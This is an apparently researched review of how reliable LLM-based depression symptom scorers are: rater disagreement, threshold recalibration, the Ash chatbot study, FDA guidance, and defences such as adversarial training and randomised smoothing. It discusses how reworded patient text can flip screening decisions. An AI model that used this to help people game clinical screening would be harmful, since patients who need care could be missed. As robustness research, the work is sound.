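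The 40% figure depends on which raters count as reasonable, and Lin deliberately chose a broad set. A narrower set of 44 raters used either the questionnaire's own instruction or a psychiatrist's role, along with digits, expected values and summed symptoms. These raters disagreed on 31% of decisions, which is probably a better guide to what competent developers would get. Disagreement fell to 12% among the 75 raters whose AUC, sensitivity and specificity all reached 0.70, but a developer needs questionnaire results to identify those raters.

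Lin had registered the hypotheses and fixed the analysis code before comparing any output with the questionnaires. The same code then ran once on 86 new interviews from E-DAIC, an extension of the collection. In these interviews, Ellie worked without a human operator and software transcribed the speech. Raters with an AUC of at least 0.70 again disagreed on 40% of decisions.

### Good ranking with a misplaced threshold

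Most of this disagreement came from raters that scored everybody too high or too low. Typical configurations of Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B ranked people almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.81 and 0.80. But out of 100 people like those in the study, 30 of whom should screen positive, the Qwen rater would flag 24 and miss 14 of the 30, while the Mistral rater would flag 80 and miss one. Around the middle of the range, raters flagged another 13 people in 100 for each extra point by which they over-rated people on average.

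Attacks can most easily flip decisions about people whose scores are near the cutoff of 10. With a rater that adds three points to everyone, these people have questionnaire totals of about 7, while with an accurate rater their totals are about 10. The same new phrase about sleep could therefore flip different people's decisions depending on the rater, even if it moved both raters' scores by the same amount. A list of vulnerable transcripts from one configuration may not apply to another.

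### Generalizability theory

An ordinary reliability check varies one thing, for instance by having the same rater score the same text twice. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced in 1963, accounts for several sources of variation at once. It divides the total variance of the scores (how widely they spread around their average) among the people being scored and the conditions of measurement.

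If a new instruction lowers everyone's total by two points, the variance belongs to the instruction. If it lowers some people's totals and raises others', the variance belongs to the interaction between person and instruction. Two coefficients then summarise how well scores would hold up under other acceptable conditions:

- Generalizability = variance between people ÷ (variance between people + variance from interactions that involve people).
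- Dependability = variance between people ÷ (variance between people + all variance from the conditions and their interactions).

The generalizability and dependability coefficients both range from 0 to 1. Generalizability is enough when scores are used only to rank people. A fixed threshold such as 10 requires dependability, because a shift in everyone's scores moves some people across it. When a service averages several ratings, the error from models, instructions or runs shrinks with the number of each included in the average.

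Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, uses simulated ratings to show that agreement between repeated runs can overstate a scorer's reliability. Repeated runs of a single configuration agreed at 0.91 to 0.94, but generalizability was only 0.74 once models and instructions counted as sources of error. Five runs of that configuration raised it to 0.78, while four ratings spread over two models and two instructions raised it to 0.88. Kishore chose the underlying variances, so the example demonstrates the method but doesn't measure how large the effects are in real scorers.

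Lin applied the method to the 330 raters that summed expected values for the eight symptoms.

| Source of differences in scores | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Model | 30.0% |
| Model and answer format together | 15.8% |
| Stable differences between people | 10.5% |
| Person and model together | 8.1% |
| Instruction | 7.7% |
| Answer format | 5.9% |
| Model and instruction together | 4.2% |
| Person and instruction together | 0.3% |
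| Everything else | 17.5% |

In the original set, the model explained nearly three times as much variance as stable differences between people did. Counting every interaction that involves a person towards the people's share raises it to only 31%. On the new interviews, the model explained 26.2% of the variance and stable differences between people explained 13.0%.

Averaging over all the models, instructions, formats and inputs raised dependability, the reliability of the scores' level, from 0.11 for a single rater to 0.55. It raised generalizability, the reliability of their order, from 0.37 to 0.85, so the order remained more reliable than the level.

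The 10.5% reflects both how depressed participants were and how they described their symptoms. The analysis can't separate these because each participant appears in the data with only one set of words. If someone describes ordinary tiredness so vividly that every model scores it too high, the analysis counts the excess as a stable difference between people. Separating symptoms from wording would take several rewordings of each interview.

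### Reworded instructions are not reworded patients

Lin's five "wordings" were instructions to the model. One told it to complete the PHQ-8 on the participant's behalf, and another told it to rate the participant as an experienced psychiatrist would. A third told it to rate only what the participant explicitly reported and to treat any other symptom as absent. A fourth told it to answer as the participant would, and the fifth told it to use every cue, including tone and what the participant avoided.

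Kishore argues that rewording an instruction creates a different instrument if it changes what is measured, for example by adding a criterion. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) similarly requires variants to keep the task or rubric, the content and the answer format constant. By that standard, only the questionnaire and psychiatrist instructions are close to being rewordings of each other. Lin acknowledges that the other three instructions change the assessment policy.

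The table shows how many decisions changed when Lin altered one choice and kept the rest. The last column shows how many changed when each rater flagged the same number of people, which removes the effect of scoring everyone too high or too low. Lin does not report this figure for the last three rows.

| What changed | Decisions changed at the threshold of 10 (median) | Decisions changed with equal numbers flagged (median) |
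|---|---|---|
| Model | 35% | 25% |
| One overall rating instead of a sum of symptoms | 24% | 15% |
| Unmentioned symptoms rated as absent | 21% | 14% |
| Answer letters reversed | 20% | 21% |
| Whole conversation instead of participant's words | 11% | 17% |
| Psychiatrist's role added | 7% | 8% |
| Compressed copy of Qwen 2.5 7B, run with other software | 21% | – |
| Automatic instead of manual transcript | 5% | – |
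| Most likely answer instead of expected value | 4% | – |

Reversing the letters altered a median of 20% of decisions, although it changed no clinical information. For one model, the share of people flagged changed by 85 percentage points. Assigning the psychiatrist's role, the mildest change of instruction, altered 7% of decisions.

Automatic transcripts are the closest thing here to altered patient text. Using them changed a median of 5% of decisions and a maximum of 37%, depending on the configuration. The transcription errors were accidental, so these figures don't measure how often a deliberate attack would succeed. They agree with Loweimi and colleagues' finding that the choice of model mattered more than the choice of speech-recognition system.

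A 5% change is much smaller than the 35% from a change of model, but a clinic can keep the same model, while patients' wording varies with every conversation. Lin lists disagreement across clinically equivalent paraphrases as an open question.

### GPT-4 with and without examples

*GPT-4 on Clinic Depression Assessment* (Lorenzoni, Velmovitsky and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-4 could classify the DAIC-WOZ participants as depressed or not. With a short instruction, GPT-4 found 6 of 56 depressed participants (10.7% recall). With four example interviews added to the instruction, it found 42 of the remaining 54 (77.8%). False alarms also rose, from 5 to 42, so accuracy barely changed, from 70.7% to 70.5%. Lin's raters likewise differed greatly in whom they flagged but little in accuracy.

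A more detailed instruction with the same examples lowered recall to 55.6%. Lorenzoni and colleagues then tried several temperatures, and recall ranged from 65% at 0.3 to 81% at 0.2. They recommend values up to 0.2, but they report that results varied between runs with identical settings and suggest averaging several runs in future. Without that averaging, the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from temperature. The jump after adding examples is much larger and harder to attribute to chance.

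An instruction's effect can also depend on the model. In *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry* (2026), an instruction framed in terms of logic changed how quickly GPT-4o mini's hospitalisation risk scores became unstable as the researchers added irrelevant variables. For a Llama model, the same instruction affected only the overall level of instability.

### Consistency as a warning sign

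Developers would like to find a good configuration without collecting questionnaires. One common check is internal consistency, the extent to which the eight symptom scores rise and fall together. Lin's raters had a high median consistency of 0.91 out of 1, but consistency had almost no correlation with AUC across raters (0.02). A model can base all eight scores on one overall assessment of a person, which makes the scores consistent even if the assessment is wrong.

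Agreement across the five instructions was more informative, with a correlation with AUC of 0.71 in the original interviews and 0.67 in the new ones. Before analysing the new interviews, Lin specified a rule for picking the configuration of each model that was most consistent across instructions. For 9 of the 11 models, that configuration had a higher AUC than the model's median configuration.

Much of that advantage came from avoiding letter answers. Lin also compared the rule's choices with a fixed default that used the questionnaire's own instruction, digit answers, the participant's words alone and expected values. The rule did better than the default for only 5 of the 11 models, and its average AUC was 0.004 lower. Disagreement across instructions is thus a useful sign that a configuration is fragile, but choosing the configuration with the least disagreement was no better than using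 a sensible default.

Lin measured agreement by correlation, so this check also misses a shift that changes everyone's score equally. If a new instruction lowered all of a rater's totals by three points, the correlation would still be perfect, although many of the rater's decisions would change.

Consistent errors also occur outside mental health. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models on judging which of two answers was better. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave nearly the same verdicts when asked again, with reliability above 0.95. Yet both chose answers partly because of the position in which they appeared, departing from an even split by 19 and 12.5 percentage points respectively.

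### Recalibration with 40 questionnaires

Many raters ranked people well but flagged too many or too few of them, so Lin tested whether a small local sample could reset the raters' thresholds. In each of 200 random splits, Lin used 40 participants' questionnaires to select raters with an AUC of at least 0.70 and adjust their thresholds, then evaluated those raters on the remaining participants.

One method set the threshold so that the rater flagged about as many of the 40 people as the questionnaire did. This cut disagreement from 40% to 20% and raised accuracy from 61% to 75%. The table compares this method with the others, using the questionnaire result as the correct answer for sensitivity and specificity.

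| Method | Disagreement | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold of 10 | 40% | 61% | 83% | 67% |
| Subtract the average over-rating | 18% | 75% | 39% | 92% |
| Linear regression | 16% | 75% | 42% | 91% |
| Logistic regression | 17% | 75% | 45% | 89% |
| Match the number of positive questionnaires | 20% | 75% | 56% | 84% |
| Keep at least 80% of known positives | 27% | 68% | 78% | 68% |

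About 70% of participants were below the questionnaire threshold, so a program that flagged nobody would be right about 70% of the time. The methods that reached 75% accuracy were only about five points better, and they missed far more people who should have screened positive than the original threshold did. A service that cares most about missed cases might reasonably prefer the last method, despite its lower accuracy.

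Resetting a threshold can't fix disagreement between raters about how to rank people. When Lin had each rater flag exactly 57 people, raters with an AUC of at least 0.70 still made different decisions about roughly 18% of participants, so two referral lists of 57 people would differ by about 17 names. Recalibration also doesn't make a score less sensitive to a patient's wording. It changes which people are close to the threshold, so researchers would need to repeat any test of decision flips afterwards.

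Lin also tried setting aside people on whom fewer than 80% of the recalibrated raters agreed. The majority decision was right for 86% of those who remained, but this group included only 24 of the 45 people with positive questionnaires, compared with 82 of the 104 with negative ones. Many of the people a screen is meant to find would therefore need further review.

Some adjustments did not transfer well to the 86 new interviews. Subtracting the average over-rating measured on the original set lowered the median share flagged from 51% to 23%, below the 34% with positive questionnaires. Thresholds chosen to match the number of positives in the original set came closer, at 37%.

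### The interviewer's questions and the length of the answers

A scorer that reads the whole conversation can use the interviewer's words as well as the patient's. In *DAIC-WOZ*, Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024) trained some models only on what the interviewer, Ellie, said and others only on what the participants said. On the development set, the best model trained on Ellie's questions reached an F1 score of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the best one trained on the participants' answers. Ellie asks follow-up questions when someone mentions a diagnosis or therapy, so her questions partly reveal the label the model is meant to predict.

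*When Consistency Becomes Bias* (Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to E-DAIC and ANDROIDS, an Italian collection. On ANDROIDS, one type of model scored 0.98 from the interviewer's words and 0.79 from the participants'. On held-out test interviews, the same type of model did better with the interviewer's words on E-DAIC (0.56 against 0.40) but worse on DAIC-WOZ (0.53 against 0.68).

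These models had learned the shortcut in training. Lin's models had no such training, and their median AUC was only 0.59 from Ellie's words alone. The shortcut is therefore a bigger concern for scorers trained on recorded interviews than for general models that follow an instruction.

Interviewer speech can also reduce accuracy. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, trained a system to predict PHQ-8 scores from E-DAIC. The transcripts are supposed to contain only the participant's speech, but their software attributed a median of 8% of the turns to the interviewer. Leaving those turns in raised the text-only system's average error from 3.36 to 3.76 points. They did not check how accurately the software separated the speakers. If it was roughly right, some of Lin's confirmation transcripts probably contain Ellie's words too.

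If a researcher rewords only the patient's side of an interview, the unchanged questions may keep the score from changing. For example, a follow-up question about therapy still indicates that the patient mentioned it, even though the new wording might not have prompted that question in a live conversation.

The amount a person says may also matter. Lin's raters flagged talkative participants more often than people with the same PHQ-8 total who said less (a partial correlation of 0.25, and 0.26 in the new interviews). Talkative people may differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that a longer description raises the score. In the comparisons by Norman and colleagues, length had almost no effect on which answer a model preferred. Still, paraphrases often change a text's length, so a tester who doesn't control for length could mistake its effect for an effect of wording.

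### Five checks before clinical use

Lin recommends five checks before a model's rating informs care:

1. Rate people with several defensible configurations, and report how often the decisions differ and whether the raters disagree about how many people to flag or about which ones.
2. Choose a neutral configuration in advance. Reword its instruction, and treat a large change in the ratings as a warning.
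3. Use questionnaires from a few dozen local patients to set the threshold, check that it still works in any new setting, and measure the disagreement that remains.
4. Test whether the score also responds to related conditions, such as post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), or to the clinician's words.
5. Keep the model, its compression, the software, the transcription and the instruction fixed, and validate the scorer again after changing any of them.

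The fourth check addresses a weakness in Lin's results. Among people below the depression threshold, those with more PTSD symptoms were flagged more often than their PHQ-8 totals predicted. None of the five checks rewords what the patient said, so a scorer could pass them all and still be vulnerable to a paraphrase attack.

### Limits of the evidence

Lin's models had at most 21 billion parameters, because the licences for the interviews required local processing, and the models answered without generating any reasoning. Larger models ranked people better, but even the largest varied by tens of percentage points in how many people they flagged. Kebe and colleagues, whose models had up to 400 billion parameters, also found that errors fell with size. Frontier models that reason before answering may be much steadier, though probably not all equally so. In the tests by Norman and colleagues,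 Claude Opus 4.6 departed from an even split between answer positions by only 0.4 percentage points, but GPT-5.4 departed by 8.3.

Both sets of interviews came from the same laboratory. Lin added the recalibration and equal-number analyses after seeing the confirmation results. The PHQ-8 is a self-report questionnaire, not a diagnosis, but the disagreement between raters doesn't depend on whether its scores are accurate.

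No clinicians rated Lin's transcripts, so we can't tell directly whether people would have agreed more often than the models did. *ADAPTS* (Vail, Cicconet and colleagues, 2026), from a company that develops automated ratings, offers a limited comparison. A senior clinician re-rated interviews with especially large discrepancies on the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale. The automated ratings differed from the senior clinician's by a combined 22 points, and the original human ratings by 26. That difference is small and comes from a selected group of difficult interviews, but the result suggests that human ratings of the same interview can vary considerably too.

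## Symptom scoring in use, and what a changed score would do

The effect of a changed score depends on how a service uses it. If the service only stores the score, the change doesn't affect the person. But if the service uses the score to choose who gets a call from a clinician, someone who describes their sleep in different words could miss that call. Most of the scorers covered so far rated recorded interviews or simulated people, and nobody acted on the results.

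### The Ash study

Slingshot AI makes Ash, a chatbot for mental-health support. In *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (2026), Tieleman, Bell and colleagues tested whether a model could predict users' PHQ-9 totals from their ordinary conversations with Ash. All seven authors work for Slingshot AI and hold equity in it, and the company funded the research. It has not released the conversations or the code, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

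The study covers 3,953 people who completed the PHQ-9 before their first conversation and exchanged at least ten messages with Ash in their first week (the median was 80). The team replaced the text-generating part of Qwen 3.5 27B, an open model from Alibaba, with a layer that outputs one number. They trained the modified model on 3,111 of these users. Because few of them had low totals, the team added estimated totals for another 2,413 users. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 521 of these estimates, all below 10, and earlier versions of the team's model produced the rest.

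The instruction to Claude Opus mentioned symptoms, emotional tone, and "clinical vocabulary and self-awareness". About 9% of the training totals therefore depend partly on how people wrote, which may have taught the model trained on them to respond to style.

On 422 users held back for testing, the average error was 3.98 points out of 27, and the AUC at the threshold of 10 was 0.88. The model flagged 92% of the users at or above the threshold and cleared 64% of those below it. About 80% of the test users had totals of 10 or more, so flagging everybody would have been right about 80% of the time. Of the users the model flagged, 91% were at or above the threshold, a fairly small improvement. The table shows the results by severity.

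| PHQ-9 total | Users | Predicted in the right band | Average error | Predicted below 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 (minimal) | 29 | 3% | 6.43 | 19 |
| 5–9 (mild) | 54 | 57% | 3.13 | 31 |
| 10–14 (moderate) | 92 | 50% | 3.37 | 14 |
| 15–19 (moderately severe) | 120 | 45% | 3.12 | 7 |
| 20–27 (severe) | 127 | 40% | 5.04 | 2 |

The model predicted totals too close to the average of about 16, overestimating low totals and underestimating high ones. Models trained to minimise error often do this when the text contains little evidence. If vague wording has the same effect as little evidence, it would push this model's score towards 16, which is above the threshold. SINAI's system gives unclear symptoms a 0, so vague wording would lower its score instead. Tieleman and colleagues did not test rewording, so this difference is only a prediction.

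The sensitivity and specificity imply that about 79 users had predictions below 10, but the severity bands show 73. The team probably rounded predictions before sorting them into bands, which would turn a 9.7 into a 10. In that case, six of the 422 users had predictions between 9.5 and 10, where a tiny change in wording could flip the decision.

Some of the model's apparent error may reflect real changes in symptoms, because the PHQ-9 asked about the two weeks before a user's first conversation, while the model read the week that followed.

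### From a research model to a service

Tieleman and colleagues suggest that such a model could in future monitor symptoms between questionnaires, warn when someone is getting worse, or help a chatbot adjust its support. They note that the model's average error is close to a clinically meaningful change of 5 points, and that alerts would need more validation before deployment.

There is little public evidence about which services already act on scores like these. Moen's *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?* (2026), a page from an app maker, reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 1,614 AI-enabled devices by September 2026, none of them a generative AI product for a mental-health condition. It also reports no public FDA action since an advisory meeting in November 2025, although the agency published a general discussion paper on generative AI in August 2026. *The Mind,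 the Machine, and the Model Drift* (2025), from the law firm Venable, also reported that the FDA had approved no such tool as of December 2025.

Symptom scorers may be in use despite the lack of authorised products. According to *FDA panel reviews AI tools for mental health use*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, the FDA does not regulate most AI mental-health tools on the market. A company could calculate symptom scores inside an unregulated app without announcing it.

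A clinician could correct for an odd phrase, but only by reading the transcript as well as the score. Alotaibi, Sas and Rahmani (2026), in *A Large Language Model–Based System for Depression Symptom Identification*, discussed a prototype with 14 mental-health practitioners. The practitioners valued its summaries for reducing their workload but raised the risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a program's output without checking it. A scorer that saves more time makes it less likely that anyone reads the original messages.

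### Who might reword, and why

People may want a low score if they fear losing a job or being treated against their will, or a high one if they need a place in a clinic or a benefit that depends on severity. They could deliberately attack the scorer by keeping the facts accurate but looking for wording that changes the total. This would be difficult with a scorer like the one in the Ash study, because one phrase is a small part of 80 messages, and it would be even harder if users never saw their scores.

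A writing assistant in a phone or browser can also reword messages, sometimes without the person asking. For example, it might change "I've been knackered most days" to "I have been experiencing some fatigue recently". The new sentence leaves out how often the person is tired, and the service receives only the edited version.

The assistant may edit every message in the same way, so its effects could add up over a conversation. This would be a particular problem for tracking symptoms over time. If someone starts using an assistant halfway through treatment and it makes their language milder, the resulting fall in scores could look like recovery.

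Other people don't reword anything, but their everyday language differs from the model's training text. Tieleman and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Rai and colleagues of depression and language in Facebook posts. When Rai's team trained a model on White participants' posts, its estimates correlated with depression scores at 0.39 for White participants but only 0.13 for Black participants. The practitioners who spoke to Alotaibi and colleagues also worried about cultural and linguistic differences in how people express symptoms. Singh and colleagues found that models diagnosed cases less accurately in patients' own voices, which points to the same risk.

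Writing assistants and unfamiliar idiom may affect more people's scores than attacks do, though they are not attacks themselves because nobody chooses the words to change the score. A person whose idiom the model misinterprets is likely to get a wrong score repeatedly and has no reason to suspect that wording is the cause.

### Concealed and exaggerated symptoms

Alotaibi and colleagues point out that models that identify symptoms depend on people expressing themselves honestly, and that an assessment may be less valid if people conceal or exaggerate. They don't estimate how often either happens. The Ash study provides some indirect evidence, because its users both completed a questionnaire and talked to a chatbot.

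Tieleman and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to compare 750 users' PHQ-9 answers with their conversations. In 10.1% of cases, the model classified the conversation as contradicting the severity on the questionnaire. The sample over-represented people with low totals, and weighting each severity band by its share of all 3,953 users lowers the estimate to about 8%.

| PHQ-9 band | Users checked | Conversation contradicts the total | Same answer to all nine questions |
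|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 51 | 33.3% | 25.5% |
| Mild | 180 | 20.6% | 6.1% |
| Moderate | 178 | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Moderately severe | 167 | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| Severe | 174 | 7.5% | 13.2% |

The minimal band is the lowest, so a contradiction there means that the conversation suggested worse symptoms than the questionnaire did. Some people with this contradiction may have concealed symptoms on the questionnaire and then described them to the chatbot, while others may have clicked through the questionnaire carelessly. Everyone in this band who gave the same answer to all nine questions had answered "not at all". In the severe band, a contradiction means that the conversation suggested milder symptoms, which could reflect exaggeration, careless answers, or a conversation about other things.

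These percentages don't measure how often people lied. People's symptoms may have changed between the questionnaire and the conversation, and the team doesn't report that a person checked the model's verdicts. The comparison also misses anyone who gave the same false account both times.

Unlike a rewording, a false report changes the facts in the text. If a person who sleeps badly every night writes that they sleep well, the correct sleep grade for that message is 0, even though that grade is wrong for the person. A rewording that preserves meaning leaves the evidence in the text, where a better scorer could use it. Making scorers more robust can therefore reduce errors caused by wording, but it can't recover facts that a person has withheld.

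### An example with 1,000 people

Suppose a service screens 1,000 people, of whom 200 should screen positive. Its scorer finds 180 of them and misses 20. If rewording lowers the scores of a tenth of the 180 to below the threshold, the scorer finds 162 and misses 38. Sensitivity falls from 90% to 81%, and the number of missed cases nearly doubles.

Rewording can also raise scores. If it moved a tenth of the 20 missed people above the threshold, the scorer would find 164 people and miss 36. The true proportion might be higher, since the people a good scorer misses are often close to the threshold. Even so, rewording that moves people across the threshold at random in both directions will usually lower a good scorer's sensitivity, because a good scorer finds many more people than it misses.

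The table adds two scenarios with different causes. All the numbers are invented, because nobody has measured how often rewording flips a screening decision.

| Scenario | Found | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| No rewording | 180 | 20 |
| A tenth of the people found move below the threshold | 162 | 38 |
| The same, but a tenth of the people missed move above it | 164 | 36 |
| Nine of the 180 try to lower their scores, and three succeed | 177 | 23 |
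| Half of the 180 use a writing assistant that moves a tenth of its users below the threshold | 171 | 29 |

In these scenarios, the writing assistant causes three times as many missed cases as the deliberate attacks. It affects only a tenth of its users, while a third of the attackers succeed, but it has many more users than there are attackers.

Tieleman and colleagues note that missing a case of depression is generally considered more harmful than a false alarm, but false alarms still take up clinicians' time. If the Ash model's sensitivity and specificity carried over to these 1,000 people, it would find 184 of the 200 and wrongly flag 288 of the other 800. If rewording then moved a tenth of the 512 correctly cleared people above the threshold, the service would have 51 more people to assess, and some people who needed care might wait longer as a result.

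### Should robustness tests imitate the language of depression?

In *The Role of Humanization and Robustness of Large Language Models*, Ferrario, Sedlakova and Trachsel call for testing models in the language of people with depression. They base this on experiments in which small changes, such as typing errors, synonyms or translation into another language and back, altered the output of language models. The experiments used models that are now old, such as Llama 2 and ChatGPT-3.5. Passing general tests of this kind would not show that a model understands how its actual users write.

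People with depression tend to use more first-person pronouns and adverbs, write simpler sentences, and return to the same thoughts. These patterns can change with the illness, and language itself also changes. Ferrario and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train models on suitable conversations and have therapists and patients correct the output.

Ferrario and colleagues knew of no public collection of such conversations, so they had to illustrate mild and severe depression with sentences written by ChatGPT-4, which may not resemble what patients say. The Ash study shows that companies now hold thousands of these conversations, but privacy obligations keep the data closed. The paper by Ferrario and colleagues makes an argument but reports no experiment of its own, so it doesn't show that tests based on depressed language would find more errors than general ones.

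Using style to score symptoms also conflicts with resisting changes in style. A scorer that treats frequent use of adverbs as a sign of depression may be more accurate on average, but someone could then lower their score by removing adverbs. This conflict is easier to resolve for the PHQ-9, where style matters only if the person hasn't stated a frequency, and a score based on style deserves less confidence.

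A sceptic could argue that deliberate attacks are too unlikely to justify much testing. Someone who wants a low score can deny or omit a symptom, and someone who wants a high one can exaggerate. These are easier than searching for accurate sentences that a model scores wrongly. The crowdworkers in the experiment by Mozes and colleagues needed repeated tries, even with the important words highlighted for them.

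This objection is convincing for a single screening conversation with no visible score. It is weaker where a false statement carries a penalty, as it may in a benefits claim, because people can try to change their score by choosing their words carefully without lying. It also doesn't apply when a writing assistant or an unfamiliar idiom changes the score, since the people affected aren't trying to change it. The case for testing with realistic language therefore doesn't depend on how many people would attack a scorer. For most services, testing natural rewording is more urgent than searching for the worst wording, though that search is useful for finding weaknesses.

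### What regulators ask for

The FDA has suggested testing for sensitivity to wording but does not require it. In August 2026 it published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on how developers might show that such devices are safe and effective. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, lists ten areas for testing. One of them, robustness, covers repeated runs, paraphrases, the order of the input and long conversations. Another covers differences between groups of users, including dialects, accents and levels of literacy.

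According to the law firm WSGR, the tests would apply to the finished product and not only to the language model inside it. This fits the evidence that changing the instructions or answer format can alter scores even when the model stays the same. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards, including checks for changes in users' input. Such checks could detect a shift in scores as more people start using writing assistants.

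The FDA's discussion paper sets no pass mark, and Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that it doesn't explain how developers should define the design requirements from which acceptance criteria follow. For a symptom scorer, one such criterion could be the largest acceptable share of decisions that change when the text is paraphrased. The FDA states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not set out what evidence the agency will expect from developers. The paper has received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

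Even binding rules might not cover every product that scores symptoms. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) defined mental-health devices, for the committee's November 2025 meeting, as products intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a psychiatric condition. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records the chair's statement that the meeting would not focus on broadly available generative AI tools. A tool sold to screen for depression appears to fit the definition, but it is less clear whether a general chatbot that estimates mood internally does.

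The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) held a workshop on false output from medical AI, where participants recommended that the agency update its guidance to cover AI errors. MHRA's *AI Airlock Hallucination Simulation Report* notes that language models can respond differently to the same prompt. This variation between runs is separate from any effect of a patient's wording.

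## Defences against score changes caused by wording

Researchers developed most defences against rewording for programs that classify reviews, news stories or exam answers. No published study appears to have tested whether any of these defences makes a symptom score less sensitive to a person's wording. Some symptom scorers extract facts before scoring or generate follow-up questions, but their developers added these steps mainly to make the scores more accurate or easier to explain.

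### Training on reworded examples

A developer can train a model on the rewordings that fool it. In data augmentation, the developer attacks the model, adds the successful rewordings to the training set with their correct labels, and trains the model again. Adversarial training makes the attack part of every training step. Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, describe a version in which each word has a list of permitted substitutes. If X(x) is the set of texts that those lists allow, y is the correct label and L is the error of a model with parameters θ, the aim is to find:

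min over θ of the average, across training examples (x, y), of [max over x′ in X(x) of L(θ, x′, y)]

In adversarial training, the inner maximum is the attacker's search for the most damaging wording, and the outer minimum adjusts the model to reduce the error that wording causes. Trying every combination of words would take too long, so Dong and colleagues search over weighted averages of the embeddings of each word's substitutes. FreeLB needs no list of substitutes because it shifts each word's embedding slightly in whichever direction increases the error.

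In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested eleven defences on BERT under the same rules. The attacker could try up to 50 substitutes per word and change at most 30% of the words in a news story or 10% in a film review. The table shows BERT's accuracy on the original texts and under the TextFooler attack.

| Defence | News, original | News, attacked | Film reviews, original | Film reviews, attacked |
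|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 19.1% | 92.1% | 10.3% |
| Data augmentation | 94.4% | 38.6% | 91.9% | 19.0% |
| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 93.0% | 29.4% |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 93.2% | 45.3% |
| ASCC (Dong and colleagues) | 92.3% | 28.2% | 87.8% | 19.4% |
| SAFER (random synonyms) | 94.3% | 31.8% | 91.5% | 39.5% |
| RanMASK (random blanks) | 91.7% | 37.9% | 92.3% | 22.0% |

The best method was FreeLB++, the team's own variant of FreeLB, which sets no limit on how far the embeddings can move. TextFooler still succeeded against it about half the time.

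Results on newer models are mixed. In *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3 8B with FreeLB. The model's accuracy under attack rose from 24% to 67% on fact-checking but fell from 48% to 22% on common-sense questions.

Choi (*RoParQ*, 2025) trained three small models to restate a multiple-choice question, write a paraphrase of it and check that the same option was right for both. Each test question came in three wordings, and Choi measured how much accuracy varied between them. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average standard deviation fell from 0.22 to 0.16 on general knowledge and from 0.26 to 0.20 on mathematics. Accuracy rose from 78% to 80% on general knowledge but fell from 74% to 69% on mathematics. The 70B version had a standard deviation of only 0.11 on general knowledge without extra training. Choi selected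 questions on which the 8B model was inconsistent, which makes the larger model look better by comparison and may exaggerate the benefit of training.

*Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) reviews several methods that train a model on a sentence together with a paraphrase or a version containing synonyms. A developer could train a symptom scorer in the same way. The scorer would learn to give the same correct PHQ-8 grade to "I slept badly on ten of the last fourteen nights" and to a checked rewording, and the training would penalise any difference between the two grades.

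The main obstacle to training on paraphrases is the shortage of interviews with known questionnaire scores. The DAIC-WOZ training set has 107, and rewording them adds no new patients. If one program writes all the paraphrases, the scorer may learn that program's style, much as the eye-disease grader in *RetiJev* came to depend on notes in one format.

### Guarantees against word substitution

A defence that works against TextFooler may fail against a different attack. Certified robustness requires a proof that covers every attack of a certain kind. Let D(x) be a scorer's decision whether to flag someone based on text x. The decision is certified for d words if D(x′) = D(x) for every x′ made by replacing at most d words of x with permitted substitutes. The largest such d is the certified radius.

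One way to obtain a certificate is to calculate the range of values that each layer of the model could produce as the words vary. This requires access to the model's internals, and the ranges can become too wide to be useful in deep models. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) favours randomised smoothing, which works with any model because it uses only the model's answers.

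*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applied randomised smoothing to ChatGPT-3.5. The program makes 1,000 copies of a text, keeps a random selection of the words in each copy and replaces the rest with similar words. It then discards copies whose meaning seems to have changed and uses the model's most common answer on the remaining copies.

The guarantee comes from counting. Suppose a text has n words and each copy keeps s of them. If an attacker changes d words, the chance that a copy keeps at least one changed word is

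Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) ÷ C(n, s),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. If the other copies are identical for the original and the altered text, no decision's share of the votes can change by more than Δ. With two possible decisions, the winner is therefore safe if its share is above 0.5 + Δ. CluCERT multiplies Δ by a stability factor between 0 and 1, and allows for the uncertainty of using a finite number of copies.

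Suppose a reply has 20 words, the stability factor is 1, and each copy keeps six words. If an attacker changes one word, Δ, the chance that a copy keeps at least one changed word, is 0.30, so certifying a decision takes more than 80% of the votes. With two changed words, Δ is 0.52, and even a unanimous vote isn't enough. Keeping only two words per copy would allow a certificate for up to five changed words, but the scorer would then have to work from copies in which the program had replaced 18 of the 20 words.

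The average certified radius was 1.58 words for sentences from film reviews, 3.51 for news stories and 1.16 for mathematics problems. These figures apply to shortened texts, because a language model first cuts each text down to its most informative words. The guarantee does not cover rewordings that change which words the model keeps.

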